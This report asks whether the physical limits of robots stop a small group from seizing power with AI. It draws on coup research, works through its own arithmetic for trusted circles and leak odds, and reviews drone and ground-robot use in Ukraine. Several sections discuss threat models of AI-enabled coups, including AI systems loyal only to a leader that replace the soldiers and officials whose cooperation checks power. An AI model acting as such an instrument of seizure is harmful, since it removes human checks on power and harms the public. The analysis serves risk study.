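# Do the Limits of Robots Prevent a Small Group from Seizing Power with AI?

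## What does a seizure of power require people to do in person?

A coup is an illegal and usually sudden seizure of state power by a group that uses or threatens force. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports, from the work of the political scientist Naunihal Singh, that around half the world's countries have had a military coup since the 1950s. Coups are much rarer now than at their peak, but all of them have needed soldiers to turn up and officials to come to work the next morning.

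Artificial intelligence has reopened the question of how many people a coup needs. AI systems can already do much of the planning, analysis and office work involved in seizing power, but guarding a building or holding a prisoner still falls mostly to humans. Machines cannot yet do some tasks that require physical presence, which limits what a small group can attempt. This report calls that limit the physical bottleneck. How much protection it gives depends on what people must do in person to carry out a coup. Scholars have studied that question for nearly sixty years, mostly without considering robots.

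### Coups and executive coups

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who maintain a standard data set of coups, define a coup as an open and illegal attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators or their agents hold power for at least seven days. That is a low bar, and much of what a new ruler needs from other people becomes necessary only after the first week. The definition also excludes attempts by people outside the state, such as the head of a private company.

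An executive coup, or self-coup, is a seizure of unchecked power by someone who already heads the government. In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought gave Venezuela as the best example of the whole process. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades after the middle of the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers called it authoritarian. In such a coup, the head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to draw power into the executive. This may not happen on any single day, so historians pick a point late in the process and say that the old legal order had gone by then.

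Military and executive coups require different work. A military coup packs its physical work into a short time. Time's *How to Seize a Country*, a review of a well-known coup handbook, puts the average at about thirteen hours from start to finish. An executive coup is mostly law, appointments and persuasion, and the leader who attempts one already has legal authority over soldiers and police. Force is held in reserve and matters most if somebody refuses to accept a decision.

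### Why even a dictator depends on other people

A ruler depends on other people to carry out orders. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought paper by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from this fact. Military force needs personnel, government needs civil servants, and the economy needs a workforce, so even under a dictatorship power is spread among many people. Any of them can work slowly, refuse, or tell a journalist. Davidson adds that a leader who needs supporters also needs a story they can believe, which rules out the most brazen moves.

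Rulers know that they depend on other people's cooperation. Ruth First's 1970 study of African coups, *The Barrel of a Gun*, opens with President Senghor of Senegal thanking God, and then the armed forces, for the failure of a coup against him. General Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) tried to use army units to break workers' strikes. According to Baynham in *Armed Forces and Intervention in Tropical Africa* (1986), a Major Kouandété, who disliked seeing the army used that way, turned his units on Soglo and deposed him in December 1967. Soglo had needed both the workers' labor and the soldiers' obedience.

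People who seize power still need others to cooperate afterward, whether or not there was any fighting. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread that the soldiers could not make the country work, even though they had the guns.

### Which parts of the work need a body

Scholars of coups don't sort the work by whether a machine could do it, but their accounts allow the sorting.

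Planning a seizure of power doesn't require anyone to be physically present in a particular place. It involves judging who would resist, which officers are unhappy, and what legal pretext people might accept, all of which is done by reading, thinking and writing. This work used to require several people, any of whom could leak the plan.

Plotters must tell soldiers, officials and the public who is now in charge. In the twentieth century this usually meant sending someone to a radio station, but a message can now be sent from anywhere. Getting people to believe it is harder. A broadcast from a general whom the army knows is more convincing than the same words from a stranger, and more convincing still if soldiers who plainly take his orders are out on the streets. The message's credibility therefore usually depends on having people physically present elsewhere.

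Armed presence is the obviously physical part of a seizure of power, but its purpose is often to be seen, and there may be no fighting. The amount plotters need varies widely. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* quotes the political scientist Erica De Bruin on the extreme case, in which plotters who have coordinated widely beforehand make no visible troop movements and simply announce that they have taken power. This requires fewer soldiers in the street but more people who know about the plan in advance, and a small group is short of those people.

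Detention is harder to do at a distance than any of this. To keep an official from acting without killing him, someone has to seize him and stay with him, perhaps for weeks. Killing is a poor substitute, even for plotters without scruples. Davidson points out that coups are often bloodless, and he favours the theory that soldiers go along with a coup largely to avoid a bloodbath. A coup that opens with killings probably gives some of them a reason to fight.

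Holding control afterwards takes the most people and involves the most varied work. Software can increasingly do the paperwork that ministries run on, but policing a city, repairing a power line and unloading a ship are physical work. Forethought expects that AI workers could one day make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective. Replacing striking office workers would require only software, while replacing dockers and electricians would also require capable robots. Most people in these jobs have no part in the plot and only have to keep working, whether or not they approve of it.

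### Singh: soldiers back the side they expect to win

The received wisdom is that officers win coups by turning superior force on their political masters. Sutton (2016) describes this view to contrast it with Singh's. If the received wisdom is right, a small group would fail, because a third of an army would lose to the other two thirds.

Naunihal Singh offers a different explanation in *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on some 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a data set of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. His main example is Ghana (Anderson, 2016). Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. For example, drivers can use either side of the road as long as they all use the same one.

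Davidson summarizes the argument as follows. Soldiers dread killing civilians and one another, and they want to be on the winning side of any struggle for power. Before a coup, each soldier expects the rest to defend the government. Many may dislike it, but a soldier who moved against it would expect his comrades to arrest him, and he would be right, because they expect the same of each other. These expectations reinforce themselves, and so would a shared expectation that everyone else accepts a new ruler. The plotters have to shift the army from the first set of expectations to the second, which they do mainly by making it look as if they have already won.

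A little arithmetic, simpler than anything in the literature, makes the logic easier to see. Suppose an officer must either go along with a coup or resist it. Let *p* be the chance, in his estimation, that the coup succeeds. Let *S* be what it is worth to him to end up on the winning side, counting career, liberty and perhaps life. Let *D* be what he gains, in conscience or honour, from having stood by the lawful government whatever happens. Going along is worth *pS* to him, and resisting is worth (1 − *p*)*S* + *D*. He goes along when

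*p* > 1/2 + *D*/(2*S*).

If *S* is 10 and *D* is 2, he goes along with the coup once he thinks it is more than 60 per cent likely to succeed, even though he would rather it failed. Singh's plotters try to raise *p*, the perceived chance of success, and need not change anyone's opinion of the government.

An officer cares what the others believe, so privately persuading each one would not be enough to do this. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of Singh's argument to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, which is something that everyone knows and knows the others know. Unlike private conversations, a public announcement produces common knowledge. If no one contradicts it, the silence counts as further evidence. Singh describes meetings at which a leader tells the commanders that they have all agreed, and nobody objects.

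A minority of an army can win if the majority don't know that they agree with one another. When Filan objected that one third of an army would lose to the other two thirds, Davidson agreed, provided the two thirds know that they stand together. If each of them supports the old government but can't tell what the others think, a tenth of the army might prevail, because those who object have no safe way to find one another.

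The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. Singh finds a strong correlation between success and the plotters' ability to project control. But plotters who can project control probably also tend to have more troops and higher rank, so it is hard to tell which of these leads to success. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites one of Singh's own cases, in which mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters. The reviewer concludes that loyalty outweighed messaging. In the terms above, *D* may have reached *S*, at which point no value of *p* is enough. Or perhaps those officers never believed that the coup would succeed. A single case can't separate the two explanations. Singh also finds that coups from the lower ranks mostly fail, and counts this as evidence for coordination, because junior men struggle to look like winners. But junior men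 also command fewer soldiers, so hard power could explain the failures too.

Established democracies seem to have both protections. Forethought says their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Plotters there would have to overcome both a high *D* and a low *p*.

### Luttwak: most forces never enter the fight

Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (1968, revised 2016), written as a practical handbook, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) credits it with shaping nearly everyone's thinking about coups. Luttwak defines a coup as "the infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to cut the government off from the rest. According to Time, the whole art is to identify beforehand which forces could stop the coup and make sure they don't act. The plotters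 keep most of the army out of the fight rather than defeating it.

Singh and Luttwak agree that most soldiers do nothing. Singh thinks they hold back because they believe the matter is settled, while Luttwak thinks the plotters have arranged it in advance with people they won over in the right positions. This difference affects how large the group must be. On Singh's account, a convincing show might be enough, and a small group could stage one. Luttwak's plotters need collaborators inside the institutions that could stop them, and any collaborator might talk.

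Luttwak did not think this would work everywhere. The Kirkus review of *Coup d'Etat* lists his preconditions: a poor economy, political participation confined to a few, a centralised government, and substantial freedom from foreign control. The revised edition also considers stable democracies after long economic distress. In a country where many people take part in politics and power is spread across many places, capturing a small part of the state does not give control of the rest.

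### How few soldiers have been enough

Forethought says that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. People cite this historical claim more than any other in arguments about AI and coups. A battalion is usually several hundred soldiers. Forethought's footnote gives cases from De Bruin's book that involved even fewer: 150 soldiers against President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 against Soglo in Dahomey, and 10 in Ghana in 1981.

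Baynham, writing decades earlier, likewise says that the coups of post-colonial Africa usually involved only a few hundred troops. He gives the same figure of 60 for Dahomey, and adds that Joseph Mobutu took the Congo's capital in 1960 with 200 men. In Ghana in February 1966, 500 of the army's 10,000 soldiers brought down Kwame Nkrumah. Their radio announcement still spoke for "the Ghana Armed Forces, in co-operation with the police", the kind of claim Singh's theory predicts.

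Gabon, however, is a poor example. The coup took place in February 1964 (the footnote has 1963), and French troops put M'Ba back in office within days. It fails Powell and Thyne's seven-day test because Gabon was not free of foreign control, a reason for failure that Luttwak had listed. The other cases are sound, though they all come from young states with small armies and weak civilian institutions, and a list of successes doesn't show how many equally small attempts failed. These cases show that a tiny force can be enough where nobody moves to stop it, but they are weak evidence about a large democracy, where Forethought itself says that coups, and even attempts, are rare.

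### People who must be trusted, people who obey, people who stand aside

The figures also don't show how small a conspiracy can be, because they count the soldiers who took part, whether or not they were in on the plan.

Some people, the trusted circle, know the aim and must be relied on to pursue it and keep it secret. Others merely obey, like a driver who takes a lorry where his sergeant tells him or a clerk who stamps an order that looks valid. They may learn only afterwards what they were part of. A far larger number could get in the way but stand aside out of fear, doubt or indifference. Baynham's 500 soldiers in Ghana belonged to the first two groups, though he does not say how many were in each, and the other 9,500 were mostly in the third.

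People move between these groups. A soldier who will guard a gate without asking why may question an order to arrest a judge or fire on a crowd, and the plotters then need his support, not just his obedience. Soglo had counted on the obedience of Kouandété, his subordinate. People who stand aside may not keep doing so, because their choice depends on who they believe is winning, and that belief can change in an afternoon.

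The trusted circle can therefore be much smaller than the number of people a coup needs in person, and replacing one of those people with a machine does not always remove someone the plotters had to trust. The same three-way division applies to machines. Davidson told Filan that if militaries came to rely on AI systems, the loyalty of ten per cent of them would be enough for a plotter, provided that the rest did nothing in response to a constitutional crisis.

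There are three views about how AI changes the number of people someone must trust to seize power. The first is that robots are still too weak to replace soldiers, so they must still trust a large number of armed people. The second is that a few dozen loyal people with enough drones could now do the physical work themselves. The third is that AI reduces the number even without robots, because it can take over the planning and office work and influence what everyone else believes and does.

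## How would robots change the number of people who must be trusted?

The three views disagree about how many positions a seizure of power has to fill, how many of those positions machines could take, and how many of the remaining people must be in on the plot. A simple formula separates these three numbers. It is this report's own illustration, not a published result, and its inputs are round numbers rather than estimates for any country.

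### A model of the trusted circle

A post is a position that a person or a machine must fill for the seizure of power to work. *P* is the number of posts. The machine share, *a*, is the fraction of posts that machines fill, and people fill the rest. The informed share, *r*, is the fraction of those people who must know and support the aim.

Machines need people too. The supervision ratio, *k*, is the number of machines that one person can direct at once, so each machine takes up 1/*k* of a supervisor. Each machine also needs *m* trusted support people, who repair it or control its software. With *L* leaders, the trusted circle is

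*T* = *L* + *P*(1 − *a*)*r* + *Pa*(1/*k* + *m*).

The first term is the number of leaders. The second is the number of people still holding posts who must know the aim. The third is the number of people behind the machines that hold the other posts.

Suppose there are 10 leaders and 1,000 posts, each of which needs a person or machine physically present. Half of the people in posts must be informed (*r* = 0.5), one person can direct 20 machines (*k* = 20), and every 20 machines need one trusted support person (*m* = 0.05). With no machines, the trusted circle is 10 leaders and 500 others, or 510 people. If machines fill 60 per cent of the posts, people hold the other 400, and 200 of them must be trusted. The 600 machines need 30 supervisors and 30 support people, so the circle falls to 270. If machines fill every post, it falls to 110.

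Without robots, cutting the number of posts from 1,000 to 100 reduces the circle to 60 people. Keeping 1,000 posts but lowering the informed share to 0.05 also reduces it to 60. Either change reduces the circle more than complete automation does.

### When machines make the circle larger

Handing one post to a machine removes *r* trusted people on average and adds 1/*k* + *m*. Machines therefore shrink the circle only when

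*r* > 1/*k* + *m*.

In the example the right-hand side is 0.1, so an informed share of 0.5 is well above it and a share of 0.05 is below it. With a share of 0.05, filling 60 per cent of the posts with machines increases the circle from 60 people to 90, made up of 10 leaders, 20 informed people in the remaining posts and 60 people behind the machines. The circle grows because most of the soldiers whom the machines replaced had never heard of the plot and didn't have to be trusted, whereas the people behind the machines do.

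The same inequality shows when the physical bottleneck is binding, meaning that removing it would by itself allow a smaller trusted circle. Below the threshold, better robots would not help a small group stay small unless the robots also needed fewer people to support them.

Teleoperation, the direct remote control of a machine by a person, fails the test. If every machine needs its own trusted operator, *k* is 1 and the right-hand side is above 1, so no informed share can exceed it. At *r* = 0.5, one person must direct at least three machines to reduce the number of people who must be trusted. At *r* = 0.05, no supervision ratio is high enough, because the support people alone cancel any reduction.

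This slightly underestimates how useful machines would be to the plotters, since it assumes that everyone who directs one knows about the plot. A drone operator could be deceived into thinking he is guarding a building against rioters, just as a soldier could. If only half the supervisors had to know, the threshold in the example would drop from 0.1 to 0.075.

### What the three views claim about *a*, *P* and *r*

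Robots may well be weak enough that *a* is close to zero, but the circle of people who must be trusted would be large only if *P* and *r* were also high. With no machines, the circle is *L* + *Pr*, which comes to 510 or 60 depending on *P* and *r*.

The view that a few dozen loyal people with drones would be enough assumes that *a* is close to 1, and it requires either a small *P* or machines that almost run themselves. If "a few dozen" means 40 people, 10 of them leaders, and machines fill every post and otherwise behave as in the example, the group can cover 300 posts. To cover 1,000, each machine must need only 0.03 of a person instead of 0.1, for instance with one supervisor for every hundred machines and one support person for every fifty. Even if machines fill 90 per cent of 1,000 posts and need nobody behind them, the remaining 100 posts require 50 trusted people at *r* = 0.5, which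 is more than the whole group of 40.

Forethought describes the extreme version of this view, in which leaders replace all human personnel with AI systems loyal only to them, and even one person could stage a coup. Full replacement sets *a* to 1, but in the example 100 people must still look after the machines. A coup by one person also requires that each machine need almost no looking after.

On the third view, AI shrinks the circle even when machines hold none of the posts (*a* = 0). Software that plans and does office work reduces the number of people around the leaders. If it also persuades soldiers that the coup will succeed, fewer posts need filling (*P* falls) and a smaller fraction of their holders need to share the aim (*r* falls). Without machines, a tenfold cut in either has the same effect. When machines hold 60 per cent of the posts, cutting *P* to 100 gives a circle of 36, while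 cutting *r* to 0.05 gives 90, because only the cut in *P* also reduces the number of machines to look after.

### Size and secrecy

The number of people who must be trusted matters mainly because any of them could reveal the plot. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking before the coup, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among *T* people is 1 − 0.99^*T*. This is about 99 per cent for 510 people, 93 per cent for 270 and 45 per cent for 60.

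The first reduction, from 510 people to 270, nearly halves the number who must be trusted, but the plot would still leak more than nine times in ten. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak falls to half only at about 69 people, so machines that cut a very large group to a large one don't add much secrecy. But the 1 per cent is an invented figure, and these results depend almost entirely on it.

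The best-known attempt to measure such a rate is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which examines whether thousands of people could have kept quiet about a conspiracy such as a faked moon landing. If *N* people know the secret and each has a chance *q* of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is φ = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. Grimes takes the chance that the secret has been revealed after *t* years to be 1 − e^(−φ*t*).

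He estimated *q* from three secrets that came out: the PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and a scandal over bad forensic science at the FBI. For each, he took the number of people involved and the years until exposure, assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then, and solved for *q*. PRISM (30,000 people over 6 years) and Tuskegee (6,700 people over 25 years) both gave about 4 in a million. The FBI case (500 people over 6 years) gave 2.45 in 10,000, about 60 times as high.

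Even the higher rate is one-fortieth of 1 per cent. The last column here gives the results for the circles in the example over one year at that rate.

| Case | Trusted circle | Chance of a leak at 1% per person | Chance in one year at Grimes's highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 510 | 99% | 11% |
| Machines fill 60% of posts | 270 | 93% | 6% |
| Machines fill every post | 110 | 67% | 3% |
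| Machines fill 60% of posts, informed share 0.05 | 90 | 60% | 2% |
| No machines, and either 100 posts or informed share 0.05 | 60 | 45% | 1% |

Grimes deliberately chose low leak rates to show that huge conspiracies fail even on assumptions that favour the conspirators. At his lowest rate, 510 people would have a 0.2 per cent chance of exposure in a year. If that rate were realistic, secrecy would hardly constrain a coup, and the number of people involved would matter much less than the argument about robots assumes. But because he chose the rate to be low, it can't show that a plot of a few hundred people would probably stay secret.

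### How far to trust the published leak rates

Within days, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that in some of Grimes's curves, where the conspirators gradually die off, the chance that the secret has already come out falls over time, which is impossible. Grimes published a *Correction* (2016), and the results for a constant number of people stood. Those results are the relevant ones for a coup, which is over long before its members die of old age.

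Another oddity in the formula affects only very large conspiracies. φ is a probability and can't exceed 1, yet Grimes uses it as a yearly rate, so no conspiracy, however large, can have more than a 63 per cent chance of exposure in its first year. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes kept essentially the same leak rate but worked in weeks. A "grand conspiracy" of some three million people then had a 95 per cent chance of exposure after 14 weeks. If he had worked in years, it would have taken about three years to reach that chance. For a few hundred people, the choice of unit makes almost no difference.

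The data are a bigger problem. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that there are only three cases, that the number of people in each is guesswork, and that none is a small plot of 10 or 20 people. He also finds the leak rate absurdly low, given how much people gossip. The journal's handling editor, replying to nmrqip and others, said that three estimates were better than none. That is fair, but two of the three agree only because of whom Grimes counted. He assumed that the NSA's entire staff knew about PRISM. If only 300 people knew, the estimate of *q* rises a hundredfold, past the FBI figure.

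Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes the fullest case against Grimes's paper. Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. This sampling makes *q* too high, while counting whole institutions makes it too low, and there is no way to tell which error is larger. Hagen also draws on the philosopher M Dentith, who notes that the men who exposed the three scandals were outsiders who came across the plots at work. People not counted in *T* could also expose a coup this way.

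Most of the disagreement is about *r*, the share of participants who know of the deception. Grimes assumes that all 411,000 people on NASA's peak payroll would have known about a faked moon landing, which sets *r* to 1. Hagen thinks a few hundred might have been in a position to reveal it, which puts *r* below 0.001. Grimes concedes that when some participants don't know, only those who do should count.

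Niccolò Machiavelli wrote five centuries ago, in *Of Conspiracies* (Standard Ebooks), that a secret was bound to come out once more than three or four people knew it. If that means even odds at four, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of leaking it. His explanation, which fits coups better than anything in Grimes, was that a discontented man who is told about a plot can gain by informing the ruler. He admitted exceptions, such as the Pazzi plot against the Medici in Florence, which stayed secret until the day of the attack although more than fifty people knew of it. He called such cases miracles, but if each person had a 1 per cent chance of leaking, fifty people would keep the secret about three times in five.

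He also records a plot in which only the commander knew the aim. The Aetolians sent him with 200 foot soldiers and 30 horsemen to Nabis, the tyrant of Sparta, supposedly to help Nabis but actually to kill him. The soldiers had orders to do whatever the commander told them, on pain of exile, and the plot succeeded.

A leak also has to reach someone who believes it and can act in time. Hagen gives the example of Mark Klein, a technician who alleged in 2006 that AT&T was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it, but little changed until Edward Snowden produced proof in 2013. Coup plotters need their secret to last for weeks or months, so a short period of disbelief may be enough. But governments that fear coups pay people to look for them, and Grimes's model omits detection by outsiders.

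Records of real coups offer a rough check. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 coup events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts, and 281 conspiracies, which the Cline Center elsewhere describes as "thwarted". So about a quarter of the recorded plots never reached an attempt. That is the share we would expect if a typical plot involved 28 people, each with a 1 per cent chance of talking. The figure could be too low, because many plots die without leaving a record, or too high, because a government can announce a plot that never existed. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that plotters routinely confided in 500 people with the same chance of talking.

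### What a head count leaves out

The model treats all posts alike, but in the example only half of the human posts need someone who knows the aim. If machines fill the 500 posts where people merely obeyed, every informed person stays and the number of people who must be trusted rises from 510 to 560. If they fill the other 500, it falls to 60. The average formula gives 310 in both cases. Machines will probably be better at routine jobs, such as watching a gate, than at arresting a minister, and the routine jobs are the ones where the plotters already needed the least trust.

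Some posts also affect a coup's outcome more than others. Capozza's *When Coups Win* models a coup as a coordination problem among an elite whose influence comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre, and in that model extra numbers add nothing. The commander of one armoured unit near the capital could then matter more than several hundred machines elsewhere, and *P* would be a poor measure of what plotters need.

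People also don't decide independently. According to the coordination account, soldiers tend to defect together or not at all. War on the Rocks recounts Singh's reading of the failed Soviet coup of 1991. The junta had much stronger forces, but Boris Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the junta was losing those forces. The junta's members called off the attack on parliament because they were almost certain that their troops would not obey. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) fits a coordination model to data from many countries and separately estimates how desirable a coup is, how strong the regime is and how good people's information is, none of which the head count includes.

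If people's decisions to leak are correlated, a smaller circle still lowers the risk of a leak, but by much less. Suppose that half the time morale holds and nobody talks, and half the time it fails and each person has a 2 per cent chance of leaking. Each person's average chance of leaking is still 1 per cent, but a circle of 510 now leaks about 50 per cent of the time instead of 99, and a circle of 60 leaks 35 per cent of the time instead of 45.

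Plotters need obedience as well as trust. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that security forces restrain governments partly because their members can refuse orders, and that automation weakens this check. The model leaves this out. With an informed share of 0.05 and no machines, 950 people follow orders without knowing the aim, and any of them might refuse when they see what is happening. Putting machines in 60 per cent of the posts cuts that number to 380 but enlarges the trusted circle from 60 to 90, a trade plotters might accept.

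If one in five machines is out of action at any time, filling 600 posts takes 750 machines, and the number of people needed to support them rises from 60 to 75. A fault in shared software is worse, because it can stop all the machines that run it at once. Losing a supervisor also disrupts the force, and in the example it leaves 20 machines without direction.

Finally, the model holds *P* fixed, as though nobody fought back. Resistance adds posts, since plotters who expected to hold one building may have to hold several. If machines fill 60 per cent of posts and resistance doubles their number, the circle grows from 270 to 530 people, more than the plotters would have needed with no machines and no resistance.

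## What can robots and drones do today without a person beside them?

The worked example of the trusted circle assumed that one person could direct 20 machines. The best-documented robot attack used far fewer machines per person. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade sent several dozen machines and no soldiers against a Russian position, while a hundred or more people operated and supported the machines from the rear.

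Robots and drones have become far more numerous since then, and a little more autonomous. An autonomous machine chooses its own movements, at least for a while, so it needs less of a person's time than a teleoperated one. Most of the public evidence comes from the war in Ukraine and from Chinese factories, and many of the figures come from armies and companies that benefit from looking advanced.

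### Aerial drones

The most common military robot is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. Steckler (2026) writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that Russia and Ukraine produce millions of unmanned systems a year, mostly FPV drones, and that most of these are only as effective as their pilots.

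Software mainly helps near the end of the flight. If jamming cuts the radio link, terminal guidance keeps the drone heading for a target the pilot has already picked. Other programs recognise types of vehicle, or navigate by camera when satellite signals fail. Steckler cites a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The strikes were still imprecise.

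Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law, claims much more. In an essay by Noah Smith that DeLong reposted in *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*, Azhnyuk describes a user marking an area on a smartphone. The drone then flies there, finds enemy soldiers, bombs them, checks the damage and returns. But he is describing his own industry's products, and he doesn't say how many such missions there have been or how often they fail. Steckler reports that in January 2026 the head of the same company called the state of swarming, where drones coordinate with each other, "overstated". In August, Steckler wrote that every unmanned system still needed at least one human pilot and many needed a crew.

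*Operators Become Supervisors* (2026), a blog post by an engineer who used to build military robots, reports a better ratio. It says three people using a Ukrainian system called Swarmer can control 8 to 25 drones, or about three to eight each. The post gives no source for this and counts only the people at the controls. Other people have to charge, load and repair the drones and carry them to the launch site.

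Small drones also can't stay anywhere for long. Azhnyuk mentions a pilot steering for 30 minutes on the way to a target. If a flight lasts half an hour, watching one building constantly takes 48 flights a day, with a fresh battery after each. Larger aircraft stay up much longer, but they need more people on the ground and can't look through a window. Armies use aerial drones every day to find and hit things outdoors, and the drones are very good at this, but they can't search a basement or guard a cell.

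### Ground vehicles

Most of Ukraine's ground robots are small carts on wheels or tracks. A common model, the TerMIT, carries up to 400 kilograms, has a top speed of 15 kilometres an hour and operates at a range of up to 40 kilometres (Melkozerova, 2026, *Inside Ukraine's robot war revolution*). The army had received about 15,000 ground robots by the end of 2025, and the defence minister planned to contract 25,000 more in the first half of 2026.

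Their use has grown about as fast. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* reports the defence ministry's count of 2,900 missions in November 2025 and more than 9,000 in March 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 in August. Deccan Herald attributes the earlier missions to armed vehicles, but the 9,000 probably include deliveries, because President Volodymyr Zelensky counted only 22,000 ground-robot and drone missions of every kind over roughly the same winter.

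Nearly all the work ground robots do in Ukraine is transport. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, published by War on the Rocks, reports that about 19 of every 20 robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade involve moving supplies or evacuating the wounded, and 2 per cent are combat. The Kyiv Post visited a battalion that uses only ground robots to supply a brigade's front-line units. Its commander says the robots take ten tons of food, water, ammunition and fuel to forward positions in a typical week. Soldiers who used to carry these loads no longer have to.

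RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that most of these vehicles still depend on a constant link to a human operator. An enemy can jam a radio link, and hills or bad weather can interrupt it. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits how far the robot can go, and an explosion or rough ground can cut it. The robots' autonomy is mostly limited to particular tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions on the operator's screen. RAND therefore finds that ground robots don't drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, though an operator survives when a robot is destroyed.

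Deccan Herald reports that most robots last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy finds and destroys them. *Operators Become Supervisors* says that a supply robot survives seven or eight trips on average. The post again gives no source, but the number is plausible because, at 25,000 missions a month, it would mean losing about 3,300 robots, somewhat fewer than the roughly 4,200 a month that Ukraine planned to buy.

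Official loss figures aren't much more reliable. In November 2026, Ukraine claimed to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots that year. Vivdych (2026) points out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that the General Staff's separate tally for the whole war since 2022 was only 3,213. Perhaps the larger number includes damaged robots, or several units counted the same one.

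Late in 2025, Ukraine's Third Army Corps said that one vehicle with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days. According to *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026), the vehicle needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all. A person operated it remotely throughout, if *Operators Become Supervisors* is right.

Running the robot around the clock takes three operators working eight-hour shifts, plus whoever does the maintenance. A human sentry post also needs shifts, so the robot kept soldiers out of danger but did not clearly reduce the number needed. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, doubts that ground robots could hold territory by themselves. He compared them to tanks without infantry in an interview for *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko).

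### When machines took a position

The Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard carried out the December 2024 attack near Kharkiv. It used ground robots carrying explosives, a ground robot with a gun turret, and several kinds of aerial drone. *Ukraine carries out first fully robotic operation at frontline* (Mostavlyuk, 2024) quotes the brigade's spokesman as saying that the hundred or more people involved included operators, crews, cover teams and logistics groups. If "dozens" of machines means 50, there were at least two people for each machine.

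Participants gave more detail to the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media in *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault*. Five to seven people began the planning, and the team grew as it rehearsed on a training ground. They mapped exact routes from detailed aerial images and updated the maps almost daily, because one rainstorm could make a route impassable. According to one sergeant, Russian fire destroyed none of the drones. Two ground robots got stuck in the terrain, including the turret on its way back.

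The machines did not hold the position themselves. 404 Media, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the brigade sent in people to secure it and that they found Russian bodies there.

The second case ended in a surrender. In April 2026 Zelensky announced that unmanned machines alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war. Ukraine's Arms Monitor found it unclear which operation he meant, but it was almost certainly one by the 3rd Assault Brigade in the Kharkiv region the previous summer. In translation, a sentence in his speech matches word for word one in the brigade's July 2025 post, which Defense One (2026) quotes. Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the operation, has also told reporters that it was the one Zelensky meant.

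According to Zinkevych, one explosive robot destroyed the entrance to a fortified shelter. When a second approached, the Russians held up a cardboard sign offering to surrender. Two soldiers came out, and aerial drones escorted them to the nearest Ukrainian position, where people took them prisoner. Infantry who had been waiting five kilometres away then entered and took control of the shelter.

Zinkevych gave no figure for the crew in either of his long interviews. A handful of operators may have been enough for so few machines, but infantry also took part in the operation. The experts who spoke to The Moscow Times for *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) thought the announcement was mainly a public relations move. That may well be true of the timing, since the operation had taken place nine months earlier. But the surrender seems to be real, and others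 have followed. The Lowy Institute describes three Russian soldiers surrendering to a ground robot near Lyman in January 2026.

Larger attacks don't always go as well. In late October 2026, Ukraine reportedly sent 28 ground robots carrying weapons or explosives across open ground in the same part of the front. Russian forces apparently saw them coming from far off and destroyed them, mostly with FPV drones. Axe's *Роботи замість піхоти* calls this the largest confirmed ground-robot attack of the war, but Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) treats both the number and the outcome as unconfirmed. Russian footage doesn't show whether any robot got close enough to attack.

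The public record is probably biased in both directions, because Ukraine publishes its successes and Russia publishes Ukraine's failures. Axe lists smaller robot attacks that worked during a Ukrainian counter-offensive earlier in 2026, so the loss of 28 machines doesn't show that the method is hopeless. But in all these cases an army supported the robots with reconnaissance drones, repair crews and infantry. A small group would have to provide this support itself or do without it.

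### Machines with legs

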